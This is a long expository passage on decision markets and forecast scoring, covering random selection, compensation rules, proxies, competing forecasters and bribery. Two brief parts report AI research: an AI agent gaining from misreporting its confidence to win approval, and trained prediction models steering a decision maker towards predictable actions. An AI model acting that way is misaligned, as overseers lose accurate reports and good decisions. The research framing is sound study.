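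This overstates the effect, according to the post, because the organisation may also approve some campaigns without the promotion, and traders will allow for that. The size of the overstatement depends on timing. If the news has a 90% chance of coming before the decision, approval is worth about $286,000 on average, so the organisation would approve the campaign even when no news had arrived. If the chance is only 50%, approval has a negative average value and the trick fails. The post also requires the price after approval to be at least 2% higher than the price after rejection. In its example, that corresponds to a gain of exactly $600,000, so even a small risk of approving the campaign without the promotion would make the trick fail.

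A well-informed trader may make the distortion worse by buying into a proposal he knows is overpriced, planning to sell at a higher price just before the price reaches the level needed for the proposal to pass.

The bias can also work against people who try to drain an organisation's funds. One reader of the post described a developer who asked a cooperative to hire him at above the market rate when it had no vacancies. Hiring him might have cost 1% or 2% of the cooperative's value, but the reader said he would have priced its tokens 5% to 10% lower if the proposal passed, because approval would have shown that the cooperative would hire people on political grounds. The post's author agreed that such a discount could protect an organisation, but said many holders might prefer to keep their tokens even at the lower value, leaving too few sellers to stop the proposal.

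## Does choosing at random restore honest forecasts, and at what cost?

The expert in the solar and wind example can lie about wind without penalty because the company will then choose solar and never test the wind forecast. If the company sometimes chose the option with the lower forecast, the lie might count against him. Chen and colleagues found that to give the expert an incentive to be honest, the company must give every option some chance of selection, whatever the forecasts say, a property they call full support. It must also divide each score by the probability it had given to the option it picked.

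### Why every option needs a chance

Under this demanding standard of honesty, a trader must expect to earn strictly more by reporting what he believes about every option than by reporting anything else. This must hold whatever the final forecasts are, since later traders may change them.

Suppose a decision rule lacks full support, so some set of final forecasts gives one option, say wind, no chance of being chosen. Two traders agree about solar, but one thinks wind has a 40% chance of profit and the other thinks 10%. If the market ends with the forecasts that rule out wind, the company will never score what the traders said about wind, and they agree about everything it might score. Any given report therefore has the same expected pay for both of them, so whatever report is best for one is best for the other. Since their honest reports would differ on wind, honesty can't be strictly best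 for both, whatever the scoring formula.

Now suppose the rule has full support, and the company picks option a with probability R(a). It pays the trader s/R(a), where s is his score for that option under an ordinary strictly proper rule. Before the draw, option a adds this much to his expected pay:

R(a) × (expected s for a) / R(a) = expected s for a.

The probabilities cancel, so the trader's expected pay is the sum of his expected scores on all the options, just as if the company tried every option and ran a separate prediction market on each. Honesty is strictly best in each of those markets, so it is strictly best overall. He also gains nothing by changing the odds of an option being chosen, because those odds no longer affect his expected pay.

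Chen and colleagues prove that every scheme that works must divide the part of the payment that depends on the chosen option and its result by the probability of choosing that option. The rule is slightly looser for a company that consults one expert. The company may rule out an option after certain forecasts, provided that other forecasts, arbitrarily close to those, would give every option a chance. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception would be useful in practice.

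They compare the company to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which question he is likely to pick, they will neglect the others. Suppose there are two questions, and he grades the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. He should multiply a mark on the first by 4/3 and a mark on the second by 4. A student who deserves 6 points on the first question and 8 on the second will receive either 8 or 32. The average is 14, the same as if the assistant had graded both, so both questions are equally worth studying for.

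Traders don't need to know the odds of each option being chosen in advance. The company can set those odds after seeing the final forecasts, provided everyone trusts that no option will get a probability of zero. The proof would still hold if the company chose the favoured option 95% or even 99.9% of the time.

### Solar and wind at 95 to 5

Suppose the company chooses the option with the higher forecast with 95% probability and the other with 5% probability. The expert still believes solar has a one-in-three chance of profit, while the market's forecast is two in three. He still agrees with the market's forecast of two in five for wind.

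| | Honest report | Lie about wind |
|---|---|---|
| Wind forecast | 2/5 | 0 |
| Option with the 95% chance | wind | solar |
| Expected pay for the solar forecast | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Expected pay for the wind forecast | 0 | −0.32 |
| Total | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Total if the company does not divide the scores | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Correcting the solar forecast now earns him 2/9 of a point on average whichever option the company favours, so he no longer needs to steer the company towards solar. Claiming that wind is hopeless loses him 0.32 points on average, more than he earns on solar. A smaller lie would lose him fewer points, but it would still gain him nothing.

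The last row of the table shows why randomness alone does not help. If the company draws at random but pays ordinary scores, an honest expert has only a 5% chance of receiving any pay for his work on solar. The lie raises that chance to 95%, while the company tests his false wind forecast only 5% of the time. He could do slightly better by lowering his wind forecast to just under one third, which is enough to put solar ahead. In this example, some lie pays better than the truth whenever the favoured option's chance of being drawn is above about 51%. Chen, Kash and colleagues note in an earlier paper, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, that ordinary scores are enough if the odds never respond to the forecasts, but then the forecasts have no influence on the decision.

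Dividing the scores would also correct the price of coin B, which has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads. Suppose the organiser flips the coin with the higher final price 95% of the time, and everyone learns what B is before trading closes. Someone who paid 90 cents for B gains 10 cents on average if it is the heads coin. If it is the tails coin, the organiser flips it only 5% of the time, but dividing by that 5% makes the buyer's loss twenty times his 90 cents. His average loss is therefore 90 cents, the same as if the organiser were certain to flip B, so the fair price falls to 59 cents. Dynomight proved that no payout could achieve this, but assumed that a low final price always cancels the bets.

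### What the company pays for honesty

The most obvious drawback is that the company sometimes takes an option it believes to be worse. In the solar and wind example, this drawback is small. With honest forecasts and a 5% chance of choosing solar, the company has a 39.7% chance of making a profit. If it always followed the higher forecast, the expert would lie, the company would choose solar, and its chance of making a profit would be 33.3%.

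Choosing at random is less attractive when people would mostly have been honest anyway, as in the urn experiment with human traders, where randomness caused more wrong choices than manipulation did. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the random rule gave the urn with the higher forecast a 90% chance of being chosen, and the decision maker did worse than one who always acted on a perfect calculation from all the agents' clues. Without randomness, the first of three agents learned to exaggerate both forecasts and collected far more of the pay, but the decisions stayed good because the other two corrected the exaggeration. More capable forecasters might do more damage, because these agents learned by making small adjustments, which makes it hard to discover a lie that is profitable only when it is big enough to change the decision.

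Payments also become very uneven. An honest expert puts wind ahead, so solar has only a 5% chance of being chosen. If it isn't chosen, he earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. If it is, he gains 13.3 points if solar makes a loss and owes 13.3 if it makes a profit. On the $1,000 scale, where a point is worth $500, he expects to earn $111 but has a one-in-sixty chance of owing $6,667.

The proof assumes that the expert cares only about his expected pay. If he is cautious, he again has a reason to lie. Lowering his forecast for wind to just under one third would make solar the option chosen with 95% probability. This would reduce his expected pay by only $4.44 but cut his largest possible loss from $6,667 to about $1,700. This method of dividing scores, called inverse-probability scoring, removes the expected gain from steering the decision but gives anyone who dislikes risk a new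 reason to steer it.

The organiser also faces larger losses. Suppose solar's price opens at two thirds, traders push it to zero, and solar does make a loss. In an ordinary market, the company would owe them $444. If it had given solar a 5% chance of being chosen, it would owe $8,889, and at 1% it would owe $44,444. The average cost is the same in all three cases, but the company must be able to pay the largest bill. Chen and colleagues show that if the probability of choosing any option can get arbitrarily close to zero, the organiser's possible loss has no limit.

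They suggest setting the odds from the budget. For each option, the organiser divides the most it could owe under ordinary scoring by its budget. The result is the smallest probability it can give that option without risking a payment larger than the budget. The favoured option gets the remaining probability. After the expert's honest report, the most the company could owe on solar is $333, so it must give solar at least a 3.3% chance with a budget of $10,000, or 0.33% with $100,000. To get closer to always choosing the better option, the company must set aside more money.

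### Buying contracts instead of receiving scores

A trader who might owe $6,667 would have to leave a deposit. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a version that avoids this by having traders buy contracts. Each contract names an option and a result. If the company picks that option and the result occurs, the contract pays $1 divided by the option's probability of being picked. All other contracts pay nothing, and buyers get no refunds.

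Suppose the company has a 5% chance of picking solar. A contract costs 33 cents and pays $20 if the company picks solar and loses money. The expert thinks this has a one-in-thirty chance of happening, so the contract is worth 67 cents to him, the same as a $1 contract would be if the company were certain to pick solar. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a trader's expected profit always matches what he would earn from the scores.

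Buyers can't lose more than they pay, but the organiser no longer knows the most it could lose. In an ordinary market, a contract on solar making a profit and one on solar making a loss together cost $1 and always pay $1. Here the pair still costs $1, but it pays $20 if the company picks solar, which happens one time in twenty, and nothing otherwise. Someone could buy 1,000 pairs without moving any price, and the organiser would lose $19,000 if the company picked solar.

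Wang and Pfeiffer describe two ways to shift this risk. Traders could sell contracts to the organiser instead of buying them, which would cap the organiser's loss but could leave traders in debt. Alternatively, outside insurers could take the other side of the lottery, probably for a fee. With enough insurance, the organiser could afford to give the worse option a very small chance of being chosen.

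### Traders with a stake and traders who return

Chen and colleagues assume that nobody cares which option the company takes. Suppose instead that the last trader makes solar panels. Lowering the wind forecast to just under one third costs the trader $4.44 on average and raises solar's chance of being chosen from 5% to 95%, so the trader gains from lying if a solar contract is worth more than about $5 to it. Inverse-probability scoring makes a lie that used to be free lose money on average, but the loss is tiny because the honest forecasts are close together, as in the flood-barrier example.

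*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an AI agent's stated confidence affects whether it gets approval for a task. Every forecast in this setting is scored, so there are no voided branches to correct for. The agent can still gain from misreporting its confidence because it earns a separate reward when it gets approval.

The theorem also treats each forecast separately, so it does not rule out people who trade more than once misleading the others first. Earlier research on ordinary prediction markets found conditions under which such traders still eventually reveal everything they know. Chen and colleagues argue that those results carry over if each trader's information about one option is irrelevant to the other options. They left open the case where it is relevant, which would often arise. News that electricity prices will rise, for instance, would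 affect the forecasts for both solar and wind.

### Would anyone act against the forecast?

The company already has the forecasts when it makes its draw. If the draw picks the worse option, going through with it brings no further benefit, so the company will be tempted to draw again. Traders who expect this will assume the option with a 5% chance will never be chosen, and the expert will again have a reason to misreport his forecast.

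Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with the example of a manager who uses a decision market to choose between two software developers and must be prepared to hire the slower one. They call this "simply not credible behavior" and expect that decision markets will need a more believable design before anyone uses them in practice.

When lives are involved, keeping the promise to choose at random may be worse than breaking it. Wang (2023), in *Decision Markets Implementations*, considers a doctor who asks specialists about two treatments, and writes that choosing the one they forecast to be worse "appears to be unethical". Suppose the forecasts put survival at 80% with one treatment and 60% with the other. A 5% chance of giving the worse treatment would cause, on average, one extra death for every hundred patients. Doctors justify assigning treatments at random in clinical trials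 on the grounds that nobody yet knows which is better, but here they would already know from the forecasts. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would reduce the extra deaths to one in 5,000 patients, but the scores for that treatment would then be multiplied by 1,000.

An official who followed a lottery instead of the forecast on a billion-dollar public project would have to defend the result to voters, who would see the loss but not the dishonest forecasts that the lottery had deterred. People are more likely to believe that an organisation will choose at random when it makes many small decisions and a poor one does little harm.

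### A market that chose which experiments to repeat

Scientific replication fits that description. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) started with 41 social science experiments published in a leading journal between 2015 and 2018, but could repeat only some of them. In November 2021, 162 researchers spent two weeks betting on whether each result would replicate. Each researcher started with $50 in tokens, and together they made 4,412 trades.

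The team had announced that it would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the 17 in between, so every study had some chance of selection. A winning share in one of the 24 studies at the extremes paid one token. Each study in the middle had a 2-in-17 chance of selection, so a winning share in either of the two picked paid 17/2, or 8.5, tokens. Shares in the other 15 studies paid nothing, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's design.

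| Group | Studies repeated | Results that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 10 |
| Picked at random from the middle | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 4 |

The new experiments had on average 3.5 times as many participants as the originals. The prices clearly contained information, although their correlation with the results was 0.51, weaker than the 0.67 the team had expected. The team counted this as only suggestive evidence under its own strict standard. Traders were somewhat overconfident about the top group, forecasting 87% on average against an actual rate of 83%, but that difference means little with 12 studies.

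The project showed that a real organisation can run a decision market with full support and keep its promise. It didn't show whether the random picks made traders honest, because there was no comparison market without them. Some indirect evidence suggests that manipulation was limited. Before trading, the traders had answered an unpaid survey that had no effect on which studies the team would repeat. The average survey answers and the final prices had a correlation of 0.90, which would be surprising if many traders had pushed prices far from their beliefs. But the survey also predicted the results almost as well as the market did, with a correlation of 0.48, and Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a simple poll may be a cheaper way to choose.

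Choosing at random also did the team very little harm. Holzmeister and colleagues note that repeating a study priced near 50% may teach scientists the most, because that is where they are least certain. The random picks came from the middle of the price range, so they may not have been worse choices. A company would find it much harder to keep a promise to follow a random draw if that meant building the wrong power plant.

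## Can a decision maker always take the best option and still get honest forecasts?

A company that won't risk building the wrong power plant to keep its forecasters honest can ask them for less information. The proof that every option needs some chance of being chosen applies when the company wants forecasters to have a strict incentive to be honest about every option. To choose well, the company only needs to know which option is best, and perhaps to have a reliable forecast for that one. Researchers have found four ways to get this information without choosing at random.

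### A bonus for success

Under the quadratic score, an expert who gave one project a 40% chance of success and another 10% earned more by steering the company to the worse project, because he was more certain of its result. Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric score that corrects this for a single expert. If he forecasts a chance p for the chosen option, he receives 1 − (1 − p)² if it succeeds and −p² if it fails, which is the ordinary quadratic penalty plus one point for success.

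If he believes the true chance is q, he expects to receive

q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)².

The second term lowers his expected payment if he misreports, as before. The first term rises with the chance of success, so he wants the company to take the option most likely to succeed. On the $1,000 scale, he expects $160 from the 40% project and $10 from the other. He could still understate the rejected project's chances without losing anything, but he has no reason to. The company must take the option with the higher forecast, because if it favoured its present supplier, he would again have a reason to tell small lies.

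The score no longer ensures honesty in a market, where each trader receives his own score minus the previous trader's. If the option succeeds, both scores include the bonus, so it cancels out and leaves the ordinary quadratic score, which rewards correcting errors regardless of how likely the option is to succeed. In the solar and wind example, a lone adviser would be honest because he would expect 0.16 points from wind and 0.11 from solar, but he would still lie if he were the last trader in a market.

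### A share of the profit

Chen and colleagues describe a simpler approach, in which a company offers one expert a percentage of its profit and asks him what to do. Suppose the company must choose between a safe product that will certainly earn $1 million and a bold one that is equally likely to earn $2.4 million or nothing. An expert with a 0.1% share expects $1,000 from the safe product and $1,200 from the bold one, so he recommends the bold one, which also earns the company more on average.

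This works only for some decision makers. Chen and colleagues' result excludes anyone who would prefer a gamble between two options to the better of the two, such as a council that would rather toss a coin between two towns than favour either. It does not exclude a firm that only maximises expected profit.

The firm might also want to know how likely each level of profit is, but paying for that forecast can distort the recommendation. Suppose the firm adds an accuracy prize of up to $1,000, set by a quadratic score. An honest forecast earns the full $1,000 for the safe product but only $500 on average for the bold one. The expert now expects a total of $2,000 from the safe product and $1,700 from the bold one, so he recommends the safe product even though the bold one is better for the firm.

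Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that this conflict is general. A scheme that always rewards the best recommendation can give the expert a strict reason to reveal the expected value of the recommended option's results, but not to reveal anything else about them, such as the possibility that the bold product will earn nothing.

They also show that every such scheme amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. To learn the expected value, the firm can sell him shares at a rising price, using the same prices whichever option he recommends. He stops buying when the next share costs more than he thinks it is worth, so the final price reveals his estimate.

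Othman and Sandholm's score works in the same way. Forecasting a chance p is equivalent to buying 2p shares for p² points, where each share is worth one point if the option succeeds. The share price starts at zero and reaches p when the forecaster stops buying. When success and failure are the only possible results, the expected value is the chance of success, so the firm learns the full forecast for the option it takes.

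Chen and colleagues left open how several advisers could combine their beliefs and divide the credit. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a method in which each expert holds shares, reports his private evidence and says how his recommendation would depend on the others' reports. Each expert does best by being honest if the others are honest. But the firm can't let anyone sell shares short, because an expert who profits from failure would want the firm to choose badly.

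This version also lacks an advantage of markets, which reward people for changing the forecast. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's general setting, experts must receive the same expected reward for any two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected value for the firm, even if one overturns the decision and the other changes nothing. The firm therefore pays some experts who turn out to have nothing useful to add. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing each expert's pay on how useful his evidence was expected to be before anyone saw it.

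### Forecasting something other than the result

An expert with shares has to wait for the project's result. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring forecasters on a proxy, something the decision maker can check whichever option she takes. In the paper's example, a company has developed two products and must choose one. The decision maker has a private clue about one of them, perhaps the result of a customer trial. The forecasters have clues of their own, and they forecast hers rather than whether the product will succeed. She scores them as soon as they finish and then takes whichever product looks best. Her choice doesn't affect their scores, so they can't earn more by steering it.

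Suppose each product has an even chance of success, and each clue is right two thirds of the time. A forecaster with a good clue about the first product thinks it has a two-thirds chance of success. The chance that the decision maker's clue about it is also good is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9,

or about 56%. (Wang and Pfeiffer's worked example gives 67%, but that is the chance that the product succeeds.) Another forecaster has a good clue about the second product and also reports 56%. The decision maker can convert each report back into a two-thirds chance of success. If her own clue about the first product is bad, it cancels out the first forecaster's good one and returns that product to 50%, so she chooses the second.

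For this to work, the proxy must be statistically related to the product's success, and the decision maker must know how closely or learn it from experience. In Wang and Pfeiffer's model, the clues are also independent of one another given whether the product will succeed. The forecasters must trust her to report her clue truthfully. They also shouldn't know which product her clue concerns, or they would have no reason to be honest about the other product.

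The scheme collects only information that helps to predict the proxy. If the proxy is a customer trial, a forecaster who knows that the factory can't make the product earns nothing by revealing it.

A loosely related proxy also weakens the incentives. If the decision maker's clue concerns the product the forecaster knows about, he expects to earn $3.09 on the $1,000 scale by moving the forecast from 50% to 56%. If the decision maker could score him on the product's success, he would expect to earn $27.78, nine times as much, by moving the forecast from 50% to 67%.

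A decision maker with no clue of her own can get one from somebody else. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one adviser a share of the profit in return for his clue. The other advisers then forecast that clue. Or she could ask two people for their clues and pay them for agreeing, with a deduction based on earlier tasks so that they can't profit by always giving the same answer. Both methods fail if the people who supply the clues collude with the forecasters, and the second also fails if the two people she asks collude with each other.

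In a simulation with three learning agents and a decision maker who had her own clue, it took about five million rounds for the decisions to become as good as those calculated from all the clues. Wang and Pfeiffer leave tests with people for later work.

### Making forecasters compete

Shares in a project require someone to put a value on its result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a scheme that avoids this, partly with AI systems in mind. Developers might use these systems to predict the effects of a decision but find it hard to specify everything they care about in the result.

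At least two forecasters report on every option. Once the result of the chosen option is known, each forecaster receives their own score for it minus the average of the others' scores. With two forecasters, one's gain is the other's loss. If both are honest and know the same things, each expects to gain nothing, whichever option the company takes. Steering the company towards a more predictable option would raise both scores equally, so the difference would stay at zero. For the same reason, neither forecaster would benefit from making the result less predictable, as Hudson points out in an online discussion.

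The company also needs a suitable decision rule. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more optimistic forecast for each option, then chooses the option that looks best. Suppose Ana and Ben both know that wind has a 40% chance of profit and solar has a one-in-three chance. If Ben claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company believes Ana's higher forecast and chooses wind, and Ben expects to lose $160 to her. If he claims that solar has a 50% chance, the company chooses solar, and he expects to lose $27.78.

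The two forecasters would also each gain by breaking a shared lie. If both called wind hopeless, either could report 40% and expect to win $160 from the other. Hudson proves that the company takes the best option, and everyone reports honestly on it, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing his report alone. He also proves that any scheme that achieves this while treating all options, results and forecasters alike must make the scores sum to zero.

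A company may not want to ignore the more pessimistic of two forecasts. It can use their average instead and still get honest forecasts, provided it judges gambles consistently, as someone maximising expected profit does. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may not be able to move the average enough to correct a lie that the others share.

Like the asymmetric score, this scheme doesn't strictly reward honesty about rejected options. Hudson shows that a decision maker who wants honest forecasts about those options as well can choose at random among only the options she finds acceptable. A doctor, for example, would never have to risk choosing a dangerous treatment.

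The proofs assume all forecasters know the true chances, and the incentive to steer the decision can return when they don't. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that wind has a 40% chance, but Ana thinks solar has a 38% chance and expects Ben to report 10%. If she is honest, the company chooses wind and she gains nothing. If she reports 41% for solar, the company chooses solar and she expects to win $77.50 from Ben.

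If Ben's 10% is a lie, this threat helps by discouraging him from lying too wildly about an option he expects the company to reject. But Ana has the same incentive if Ben's 10% is an honest mistake, and the company then takes the worse option. A company that believes the more optimistic forecast will also tend to choose options that somebody has overestimated.

Hudson leaves the theory of unequal information for later work but offers some evidence from a simulation with eight possible actions. Prediction models trained with ordinary scores learned to steer a simulated decision maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained to compete became more accurate overall, and the decision maker's results kept improving. This also held when the two competing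 forecasts differed slightly. However, both forecasts came from the same model, so they were probably much more alike than two human experts' forecasts would be.

### How the four compare when someone has a stake

Suppose a forecaster who makes solar panels wants the company to choose solar, though he believes solar has a one-in-three chance of profit and wind has a 40% chance. The last column of the table shows how much expected pay, on the $1,000 scale, he gives up by lying.

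| Method | What it reveals | Forecasters | Cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric score | The best option and its chance of success | One | $48.89 |
| $1,000 if the project makes a profit | The best option | One, or several with a more elaborate scheme | $66.67 |
| Proxy | Whatever helps to predict the proxy, for every option | Many | One ninth of the usual cost in the product example |
| Competing forecasters | The best option and the full forecast for it | Two or more with the same information | $4.44, or nothing if both want solar |

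The asymmetric score and the reward for profit offer the most protection, but they cost the company the most. An honest expert expects $160 from the score and $400 from the reward. Competing forecasters expect to win nothing from each other, so the company would probably have to pay them a fee to take part.

If the company scores the forecaster on a proxy, overstating a product's chance of success by ten percentage points costs the forecaster $1.11 on average, compared with $10 if the company could score the forecaster on the product's success. The decision maker's own clue may still outweigh a small lie.

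Competing forecasters offer almost no protection if they have the same stake in the decision. If Ana and Ben both want the company to choose solar, they can both claim that it has a 50% chance, and their scores will cancel out. They can't take money from the company by colluding, but the company can't penalize them for lying together either.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) gives a general condition for honest advice from an adviser with a stake in the decision. His expected loss from lying must exceed the most he could gain through the decision plus an allowance for any influence he has over the evidence used to judge him. If payments can vary by up to $1,000 and he could shift the probabilities behind that evidence by one percentage point, the allowance is $20. Della Penna treats collusion as a separate problem that this condition doesn't solve.

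A solar contract could easily be worth more to the panel maker than any amount in the table. The company could raise the payments, or it could compensate him directly for what he would lose if it chose wind. Boutilier develops the second approach in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011).

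## Can forecasters with a stake be paid to tell the truth?

In the flood-barrier example, an eight-point lie costs the fifth forecaster 0.0064 of the payment scale. If he is a contractor who stands to gain $1 million from the barrier, the scale must exceed $156 million to make the lie unprofitable. On that scale, an honest forecast of 18% would earn him about $133 million on average. If the barrier cost $20 million, the city would be paying one forecaster more than six times that amount.

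### Cancelling the stake

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposes a cheaper method, which he calls a compensation rule. The decision maker pays the forecaster an ordinary proper score plus whatever he loses from the action taken. The city would pay the contractor his score, plus $1 million if it does not build. He then receives $1 million whether or not the city builds, so only his score depends on his forecast, and even the $1,000 scale gives him a reason to be honest.

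Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty the forecaster's best policy only if it equals a proper score minus his gain from the action. The city could therefore charge the contractor $1 million if it builds, instead of paying him $1 million if it doesn't. His incentives would be the same, but he would refuse to take part. An employer might be able to impose such terms on its staff. But a volunteer who expects the city to build anyway will take part only if he ends up at least as well off as he would with the barrier, so the city has to offer him the full $1 million if it doesn't build.

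The city does not have to reveal its threshold, because it can promise to settle the difference after it acts. Hiding the threshold while paying ordinary scores would reduce the incentive to lie but not remove it, because the contractor could still guess roughly where the threshold was.

Ignoring anyone with a stake can exclude the best-informed forecaster. Boutilier's 2012 version gives the example of a company that asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product before paying for the research. She would gain influence if the project went ahead, but she may also know the most about it. The company will usually have at least a rough idea of what she would gain.

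A rough estimate of the forecaster's benefits helps only in proportion to its precision. If the decision maker knows each possible benefit to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying, or at most δ if the decision maker always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle. Suppose the city knows that the contractor's profit would be between $900,000 and $1.1 million, and pays him $1 million if it doesn't build. If his profit would be $1.1 million, he still gains $100,000 from the barrier. If it would be $900,000, he is $100,000 better off without the barrier, so he has a reason to understate the risk. Deterring an eight-point lie would take a scale of $15.6 million, a tenth of what the city needed before. For a $100,000 scale to be enough, the city would have to know his profit to within $640.

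Boutilier also limits the harm that the remaining lies can do. A lie matters only if it changes the action, and near the threshold the two actions are almost equally good. Suppose the barrier would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million of damage in a severe surge, so that it is worth building if the chance of a surge is above 20%. When the honest mean is 18.4%, building it by mistake loses the city $1.6 million on average. Paying the contractor $1 million to prevent that mistake is just worthwhile, but the city would owe him the same sum whenever it didn't build, even when the honest mean was far from 20%. Boutilier accepts that compensation makes sense only when the forecaster's stake is small compared with the decision maker's.

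### Sharp triggers and gradual responses

The city could also make lying less useful by building nothing if the pooled forecast is 15% or lower, the whole barrier if it is 25% or higher, and a proportionate part in between. If a partial barrier would be useless, the city can instead draw its threshold at random between 15% and 25% after the forecasts are in. A pooled forecast of 18% then gives a 30% chance of a full barrier.

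The table compares the two rules for a forecaster whose stake in the full barrier is $1,000 and whose payment scale is $100,000. As before, he believes the chance is 18% and the honest mean is 18.4%.

| | Sharp trigger at 20% | Gradual response, 15% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Response if he is honest | none | 34% of the barrier |
| His best lie | eight points | one point |
| What the lie costs him | $640 | $10 |
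| What he gains from the decision | $1,000 | $20 |
| Response after the lie | full barrier | 36% of the barrier |
| City's average loss if he is honest | $0 | $544,000 |
| City's average loss after the lie | $1.6 million | $576,000 |

Under the gradual rule, raising his report by x raises the mean by x/5 and the response by 2x, which is worth $2,000x to him. The lie costs him $100,000x², so his net gain is greatest when x is 0.01, or one point. If he were the only forecaster, each point would move the response five times as far, and his most profitable lie would be five points.

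Under the gradual rule, even when everyone is honest, the city builds part of a barrier it shouldn't build. With an honest mean of 18.4%, the sharp trigger does better unless the chance of a successful lie is above about 35%. The gradual rule also offers little protection against large stakes. On the same $100,000 scale, the contractor with $1 million to gain would report 51%, enough to get the full barrier, and the lie would cost him only about $11,000.

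Paying forecasters more can't fully prevent manipulation when a decision changes sharply at a threshold. Wüthrich and colleagues consider a decision that is meant to jump by an amount d when the forecasts cross the threshold. They prove that under any payment scheme, there are beliefs for which the actual decision differs from the intended one by at least d/16. This holds for any finite budget and however small the forecasters' stakes, because a forecaster whose belief is close enough to the threshold can misreport to cross it and lose almost no payment.

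### How much manipulation a budget leaves

For gradual responses, Wüthrich and colleagues show how the unavoidable manipulation depends on four quantities. When the decision follows the average forecast, its size is roughly

γℓ² / (βn),

where γ is the forecasters' total stake per unit of the decision, β is the total budget for paying them, n is their number, and ℓ is the slope, meaning how fast the decision responds to the average.

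This follows from the flood-barrier arithmetic. With a fixed budget, each forecaster's payment scale is β/n and his influence on the decision is ℓ/n. Adding forecasters shrinks both in proportion, so each one still exaggerates by the same amount, which is proportional to his stake times ℓ/β. But that exaggeration moves the decision by only ℓ/n times its size, so its effect falls as n grows. In the example, the stake γ is $1,000, β is $500,000, n is 5, and ℓ is 10 because a ten-point rise in the pooled forecast takes the response from nothing to full. The formula gives 4% of the barrier, but it leaves out constants. Under the quadratic score, the exact figure is half that, the two percentage points in the table.

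The formula is also a lower bound, apart from constants and a factor that grows slowly with the number of forecasters. For any scheme, some set of beliefs leads to at least that much distortion, even if the city departs from its intended rule to make lying harder.

Wüthrich and colleagues then describe an "adaptive-payment mechanism" that comes close to the bound. It keeps the intended decision rule and penalizes inaccuracy most steeply where the decision responds most to the reports, much as Boutilier had suggested concentrating penalties near the threshold. With a single forecaster and a decision that responds to reports between 15% and 25%, the mechanism penalizes an exaggeration within that range eleven times as heavily as one of the same size outside it.

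"Close" here refers to the formula. With five forecasters, the proven upper bound on manipulation under this mechanism is more than 20,000 times the proven lower bound for any mechanism. The theory is therefore a better guide to which changes help than to how much manipulation a city should expect. Doubling the number of forecasters helps as much as doubling the budget, and halving the slope helps twice as much as either. Extra forecasters don't help if they bring proportionate stakes of their own, and people who each earn less may also put less work into their forecasts.

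A simulated lender shows how many forecasters this can take. Wüthrich and colleagues based the simulation on 79 loans of about $80 to farmers in Uganda, 85% of whom repaid in full. Neighbours forecast whether each borrower would repay, and a friend of the borrower could offer them bribes. With ten neighbours, and lending that responded steeply to their forecasts, the lender earned slightly less than it would have by lending the full amount to everyone. With 500 neighbours, its profit rose from 2% to 3.75% of the maximum loan, so collecting 500 forecasts earned it an extra $1.40 on an $80 loan. When its lending responded more gently, the lender earned more than it would have by lending to everyone, even with ten neighbours.

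### Forecasters who take bribes

A bribe is a stake that someone else has to pay for, so whoever consults the forecasters may be able to make bribery unprofitable. In Wüthrich and colleagues' example, a city will invest between $30 million and $130 million in flood barriers, in line with the average forecast, and a construction company keeps 5% of what the city spends. Under the adaptive-payment mechanism, a budget of $100 million is enough to prevent bribery if the city consults one expert, $5 million if it consults 20, and $1 million if it consults 100.

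These figures depend on the kind of bribe. The model lets the company offer an expert only a share of the whole investment, including the $30 million that the city would spend anyway, so even a small influence is expensive to buy. A company that could pay for a particular report would spend much less. With 20 experts and the $5 million budget, an expert who believes the chance is 18% but reports 100% gives up about $28,000 in expected pay. His report raises the investment by $4.1 million, which is worth $205,000 to the company. A flat bribe of $50,000 would leave them both better off. An expert who owned the company would report 100% without a bribe.

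### When other traders know about the stake

Markets may recover the truth even if nobody compensates the interested trader. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (2011), Chen and colleagues study a market with two traders who each have some private information. The first has an outside incentive, as the vaccine maker in their flu example might. The second trades last and cares only about profit in the market.

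Suppose the maker's information puts the chance of a severe flu season at either 60% or 40%, and the second trader knows nothing more. Each extra point on the final price is worth $4.50 to the maker. The paper uses the logarithmic score, but the quadratic score on the $1,000 scale makes the sums easier. If the second trader believed a price of 60%, a maker whose information indicated 40% could raise the price to 60% at a cost of $40 and gain $90 in sales. The second trader therefore has no reason to believe a price of 60%.

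A maker with good news can convince the second trader by moving the price further, to just above 70%. This costs the maker about $10, but it would cost a maker with bad news more than $90 and so would never be worthwhile. The second trader can therefore infer that the news is good. He lowers the price to 60%, collecting the maker's $10, and the final price is correct. An expensive qualification signals ability in the same way when only able workers find it worth acquiring.

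All the information can survive in this way if the maker would pay to push the price at least as high with good news as with bad news. This condition always holds when the two traders' information is independent. It can fail if being believed is worth much more to the maker when its news is bad, and then no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither trader can gain by changing alone) reveals everything. Under the quadratic score, a large enough stake also makes the method fail, because a maker with bad news can never lose more than $360. The logarithmic score avoids this because the loss grows without limit as the price approaches 100%.

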